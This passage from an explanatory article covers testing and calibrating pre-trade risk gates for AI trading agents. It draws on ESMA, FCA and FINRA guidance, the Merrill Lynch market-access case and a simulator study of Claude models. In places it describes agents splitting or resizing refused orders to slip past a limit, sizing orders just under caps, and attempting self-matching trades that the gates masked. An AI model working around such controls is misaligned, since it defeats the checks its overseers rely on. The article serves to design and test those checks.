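A recording is less reliable for predicting what the agent will do. Once the new gate refuses an order that the old one passed, the model might resize it, split it or give up, and the rest of the recording no longer applies. Mazumder and Lia's software therefore uses recorded responses while the agent makes the same calls, then switches to live tools. For a trading agent, the live tools would have to connect to a simulator.

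Comparisons between two versions of an agent should use the same faults at the same points. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this by generating its faults from fixed random seeds. It applies them at each step, so longer tasks encounter more of them. With a 10% chance of a fault per step, a five-step task has a 41% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). A version that makes more tool calls can therefore look less reliable only because it encountered more faults.

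Testing should also cover load. ESMA expects firms to have reasonable assurance that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. For one agent, that is a few orders a minute. The standard is harder for a broker to meet, because thousands of customers' agents may react to the same headline at once.

### When to test again

ESMA expects firms to test their pre-trade controls before deployment and after any major change to the algorithm that runs them. Firms should also test them after an incident suggesting that a control may not work as designed, and after a change in market conditions that could make a control ineffective. ESMA considers it good practice to test after every recalibration too, and to monitor the new settings once they are live.

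The test orders take seconds to run, so a builder can run them after every change to the gate's code or settings. A new version of the model may well change the size and frequency of the orders, so the builder should recheck whether the limits still fit, even though the gate's arithmetic is unaffected.

ESMA's briefing advises firms, in its discussion of calibration, to consider the full range of trading signals their systems may act on and whether deterministic or non-deterministic technology generates them. It mentions generative AI by name. The passage mainly concerns AI that produces a signal for a conventional algorithm to execute, and it doesn't explain how to turn the advice into a number.

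One sensible reading is that the builder should look at the orders an agent could send, as well as those it usually sends. If an agent buys 100 shares in 97 out of 100 runs of the same scenario and 1,000 shares in the other three, its median order is 100 shares, and a single test run would probably show nothing unusual. The builder needs to see the whole distribution of orders, particularly the largest ones.

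### Which statistics to keep

At a minimum, ESMA expects firms to count how often each control triggers over a set period and to use the counts when they revise the limits. With a language model, a raw count can mislead, because an agent may submit 20 variations of one refused order. I would keep these figures for each check:

- the number of refusals, and the number of separate intents behind them;
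- refusals that a person later judged to be wrong;
- bad orders that passed and came to light afterwards;
- orders between 80% and 100% of the limit;
- whether the agent corrected, split, repeated or abandoned the order after a refusal.

A check that never triggers may be too loose, disconnected or not yet needed. The test orders can rule out a disconnected check. If the largest order in six months reached only 2% of the limit, the limit is probably too loose. A growing number of orders at 99% of the limit suggests that the agent is sizing its orders to fit under it, which is fine if the running totals stay within their own limits.

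The number of rejected orders also depends on how a control works. In the simulated market of *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), an agent had an average of 62.3 orders rejected without its risk gate and 22.0 with it. The gate cut oversized position targets before they became orders, so fewer orders had to be rejected later.

### Merrill Lynch's 25-million-share limit

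In September 2016 the brokerage Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $12.5 million for setting limits too high to work, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). It was then the SEC's largest penalty under the Market Access Rule. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

*Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, SEC Actions' summary of the SEC's order, lists hard blocks on order quantity, value, limit price and duplicates, but some of the limits were too high to stop orders far larger than a stock's daily volume. In July 2011, most orders from the unit serving institutions had a value limit of $250 million and a quantity limit of between 5 million and 25 million shares. One stock with a 5-million-share limit traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could have been 63 times the daily volume.

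The SEC found that the firm disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In April 2013, the firm used the wrong algorithm for a customer's order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, a software company. The price fell by more than 99% in under two seconds. The order was less than a tenth the size of the lowest of those quantity limits.

The previous September, a trader had sent an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco, an industrial company, for immediate execution, although the customer had wanted it spread over the day. The price rose 4% in less than two seconds. The quantity was correct, so a cap on the parent order would have helped only if it had been lower for immediate orders than for gradual ones.

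In the third case, a trader entered a market order to sell 400,000 shares of the oil company Anadarko, about 12% of the stock's average daily volume, with less than a minute of trading left on 17 May 2013. The trader then worried that part of the order was stuck in the firm's system and sent another for 150,000. The price fell from $90.24 to $0.01, according to *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), published by ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. The exchanges cancelled the trades at or below $87.56.

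After the SEC began investigating, Merrill Lynch cut some of its 25-million-share limits to 50,000. A 50,000-share limit on orders for immediate execution would have stopped all three.

The firm had been reviewing its controls throughout. The reviews confirmed that the controls were in place and functioning as expected, but did not cover whether the limits were low enough to be effective. A table of test orders would not have shown that the limit was too high either, since the gate would correctly have passed 24,999,999 shares and refused 25,000,001. But between July 2011 and October 2014, the firm asked exchanges to cancel clearly erroneous trades more than 200 times, and each request was a sign that an order it should have blocked might have got through.

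### Setting a limit from data

To choose a cap on order value, a builder needs a record of good orders, an estimate of what bad ones would cost, and the largest loss the account can bear. Suppose an account holds $120,000, and for 80 trading days a person has approved or refused each of its agent's orders. The person approved 1,000 orders, and another ten were plainly wrong, with values of $1,000, $1,500, $2,500, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000, $15,000, $30,000, $60,000 and $100,000.

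The loss the account can bear limits how high the cap can be. If the owner can accept losing $1,500 on one bad order, and the price might fall 20% before anyone notices, the cap can be at most $1,500 / 0.20 = $7,500.

Below that, choosing a cap is a trade-off between letting bad orders through and refusing good ones. The table shows what each cap would have cost over the 80 days if the agent had traded without a reviewer, assuming that a bad order costs 5% of its value on average by the time someone has reversed it and that refusing a good order costs $10 in missed gains and the owner's time.

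| Cap | Good orders refused | Bad orders refused | Cost of refusing good orders | Loss from bad orders that pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 100 | 8 | $1,000 | $125 | $1,125 |
| $3,000 | 30 | 7 | $300 | $250 | $550 |
| $5,000 | 4 | 6 | $40 | $450 | $490 |
| $10,000 | 0 | 4 | $0 | $1,150 | $1,150 |
| $50,000 | 0 | 2 | $0 | $3,400 | $3,400 |
| None | 0 | 0 | $0 | $11,400 | $11,400 |

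The $5,000 cap has the lowest total and satisfies the upper bound. The $3,000 cap is nearly as good, and with only ten bad orders, the difference between them means very little. Avoiding a cap like $50,000 matters much more, because it lets through most of the bad orders, even though it never interferes with good ones.

An owner will also be tempted to switch off the $2,000 cap, because 100 of its 108 refusals are wrong. A good compromise is a hard block at $5,000 and a soft block at $3,000. The soft block would hold 26 good orders over the 80 days, about one every three days, and would give a person the chance to catch the bad order for $4,000.

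These figures hold only if a refused order stays refused. If the agent splits the $100,000 order into 20 orders of $5,000, the whole loss still occurs unless a daily cap or an intent ledger stops them. The person may also have approved some bad orders, which the table counts as good. The good orders came from one version of the model in one kind of market.

The same method works for other limits with different units. For a large account, the cap on quantity should depend on the stock's normal trading volume, and Merrill Lynch's limits evidently were not set this way. ESMA expects a firm to document its method and reasons, using quantitative data. A table like the one above, with the date and model version, would be a decent start.

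Position caps have a different cost, because they limit gains as well as losses. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* compared several policies on position size and turnover. The strictest, with a 20% position limit, had the lowest return (0.243), but also the lowest volatility and the smallest fall from a peak. A loose 50% policy returned 0.459, but it filled a smaller share of its orders and lost more to slippage, the gap between expected and actual prices. The data was synthetic, so the returns mean little, but a builder can run the same comparison on an agent's own history.

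### What the gates cost in TradeGauntlet

The most detailed measurements of how order gates affect language-model traders come from TradeGauntlet, a simulator Nandi and colleagues built. It matches orders for one instrument by price and then by time, as an exchange does, and allows partial fills. Random seeds fix the background price movements and trading in advance, so the researchers could test different gates on the same market.

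They ran 1,680 sessions of 12 simulated minutes each, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Every minute, the model received the current orders in the market, its own orders and fills, and the reasons for any refused orders. It then replied with new orders. In half the sessions it had to buy 40 lots (units of trading) cheaply, and in the other half it had to act as a market maker. The markets included price jumps, reversals and sudden shortages of other traders' orders.

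Every session limited the account's worst-case position. The researchers also compared having no gate with using one of two gate designs. The per-order gate refused any limit order larger than twice the usual quantity at the best prices, any order that would put the account at a third price level on one side, and any order that would trade with one of the account's own. The aggregate gate applied the same rules and capped the total quantity waiting on each side. The researchers tested both gate designs only on Haiku, and ran Sonnet with the aggregate gate or none.

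A separate program searched the orders for four patterns that could suggest misconduct. In three of them, the account displays a large quantity of orders on one side of the market, trades on the other side, and then cancels the displayed orders. The fourth is the self-match. The models triggered no alerts when they were buying, and only self-match alerts when they were making a market.

| Model | Prompt | Gate | Sessions with a self-match | Average two-sided fills (lots) |
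|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku | Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku | With reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku | With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet | Task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet | Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

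Two-sided fills, the smaller of the amounts bought and sold, are a fair measure of how much market making the model completed. Sonnet's fills fell by roughly 15%, or 3.2 lots, averaged across both prompts. Only 9 of the gate's 89 refusals came from the cap on total quantity, so a builder who measured only the overall drop in fills might have loosened the wrong limit.

The conduct reminder helped Sonnet but reduced Haiku's fills by 2.8 lots, or about a fifth, so prompt changes need testing on the model that will use them.

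### Why zero alerts can mean very little

The gates reject every order that would self-match, which guaranteed the zeros in the table. Sonnet still submitted 16 such orders, so the zeros don't show that it had become more careful.

Nandi and colleagues prove a similar result for one of the other patterns. The aggregate gate limits the account's waiting orders on each side to twice the usual quantity at the best prices, while the matching alert requires at least three times the usual quantity. As long as the gate's multiple is below the alert's, the alert cannot go off, however the agent behaves.

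To judge the agent, a builder should count all the orders it attempts, including refused ones, or run it in a simulator with the pre-trade check turned off. Alerts can still be informative if they detect something the check doesn't block. Checks on individual orders can also miss a harmful pattern spread over several small orders.

### How a test can understate the cost

TradeGauntlet also tested the gates on simple programs with legitimate strategies. The cap at twice the usual quantity had almost no effect on two programs that bought gradually or on a small market maker. A patient market maker lost 31% of its volume, but its profit did not detectably change and it carried less risk. Measuring volume alone would have made this look like the cap's most harmful effect. Halving the cap was much more damaging. One of the gradual buyers completed 20 percentage points less of its order, and two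 larger market makers could hardly trade at all.

A test also needs to run for considerably longer than the longest time window in any of the controls. Both gates could include a throttle that refused new orders once more than 90% of the account's orders over the past 30 minutes had been cancelled. Under the aggregate gate with this throttle, a large market maker lost about 14% of its volume in 12-minute sessions. In one-hour sessions it lost 75%, because the throttle kept blocking its new orders.

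Alerts can be wrong too. A detector the researchers trained to recognise manipulative trading flagged 15 of 100 sessions of the same legitimate market maker, which replaced its quotes often. Halting the account on every alert would wrongly stop this market maker in about one session in seven.

These results come from a simplified market with one account, one instrument, no delays and a fixed supply of other orders. The researchers found that a day of real prices for five US stocks was two to four times as volatile over a minute as the simulated prices. The study covers two models from one company and one wording of each prompt. The researchers also excluded sessions with unreadable replies from their comparisons, which may have biased them. The 15% is therefore best treated as evidence that a gate's cost can be noticeable, and each builder has to measure it for their own agent. The study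 also can't show how often agents match with themselves in real markets.

### What supervisors have found

In a 2025 review of ten trading firms, the FCA found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls and that most set them according to the type of algorithm and asset. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff did not understand well how they worked. Some firms tested without a written policy, or tested only whether an algorithm functioned and relied on post-trade surveillance to catch misconduct. One of the better practices was an inventory listing each algorithm's intended behaviour, its owner, who could operate it and, in some cases, its risk limits. Someone running three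 agents could keep the same inventory on one page.

FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) devotes a chapter to the Market Access Rule, and its criticisms are closer to the Merrill Lynch case. FINRA found that some brokers had thresholds that were unreasonable for their business, and some could not produce documents to justify theirs. Some relied on other companies' tools without understanding them, or let an exchange choose the limits. Others looked at each control separately and missed problems such as a customer sending too many messages in total across several connections.

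FINRA doesn't say how many brokers had each problem, and the FCA looked at a small group of specialist firms, so neither reliably shows how common these failures are. Their findings also aren't about customers' AI agents.

Some of the remedies would still work well for agents. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order held by a soft block, and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. It also criticises brokers that raise a customer's limit during the day without approval, or without making sure the old limit is restored. An owner who raises an agent's cap from $5,000 to $20,000 for one large purchase can easily forget to lower it again. The gate should give every temporary increase an expiry time, and the test orders should include one for $5,001 just after the increase expires, to check that the old cap applies again.
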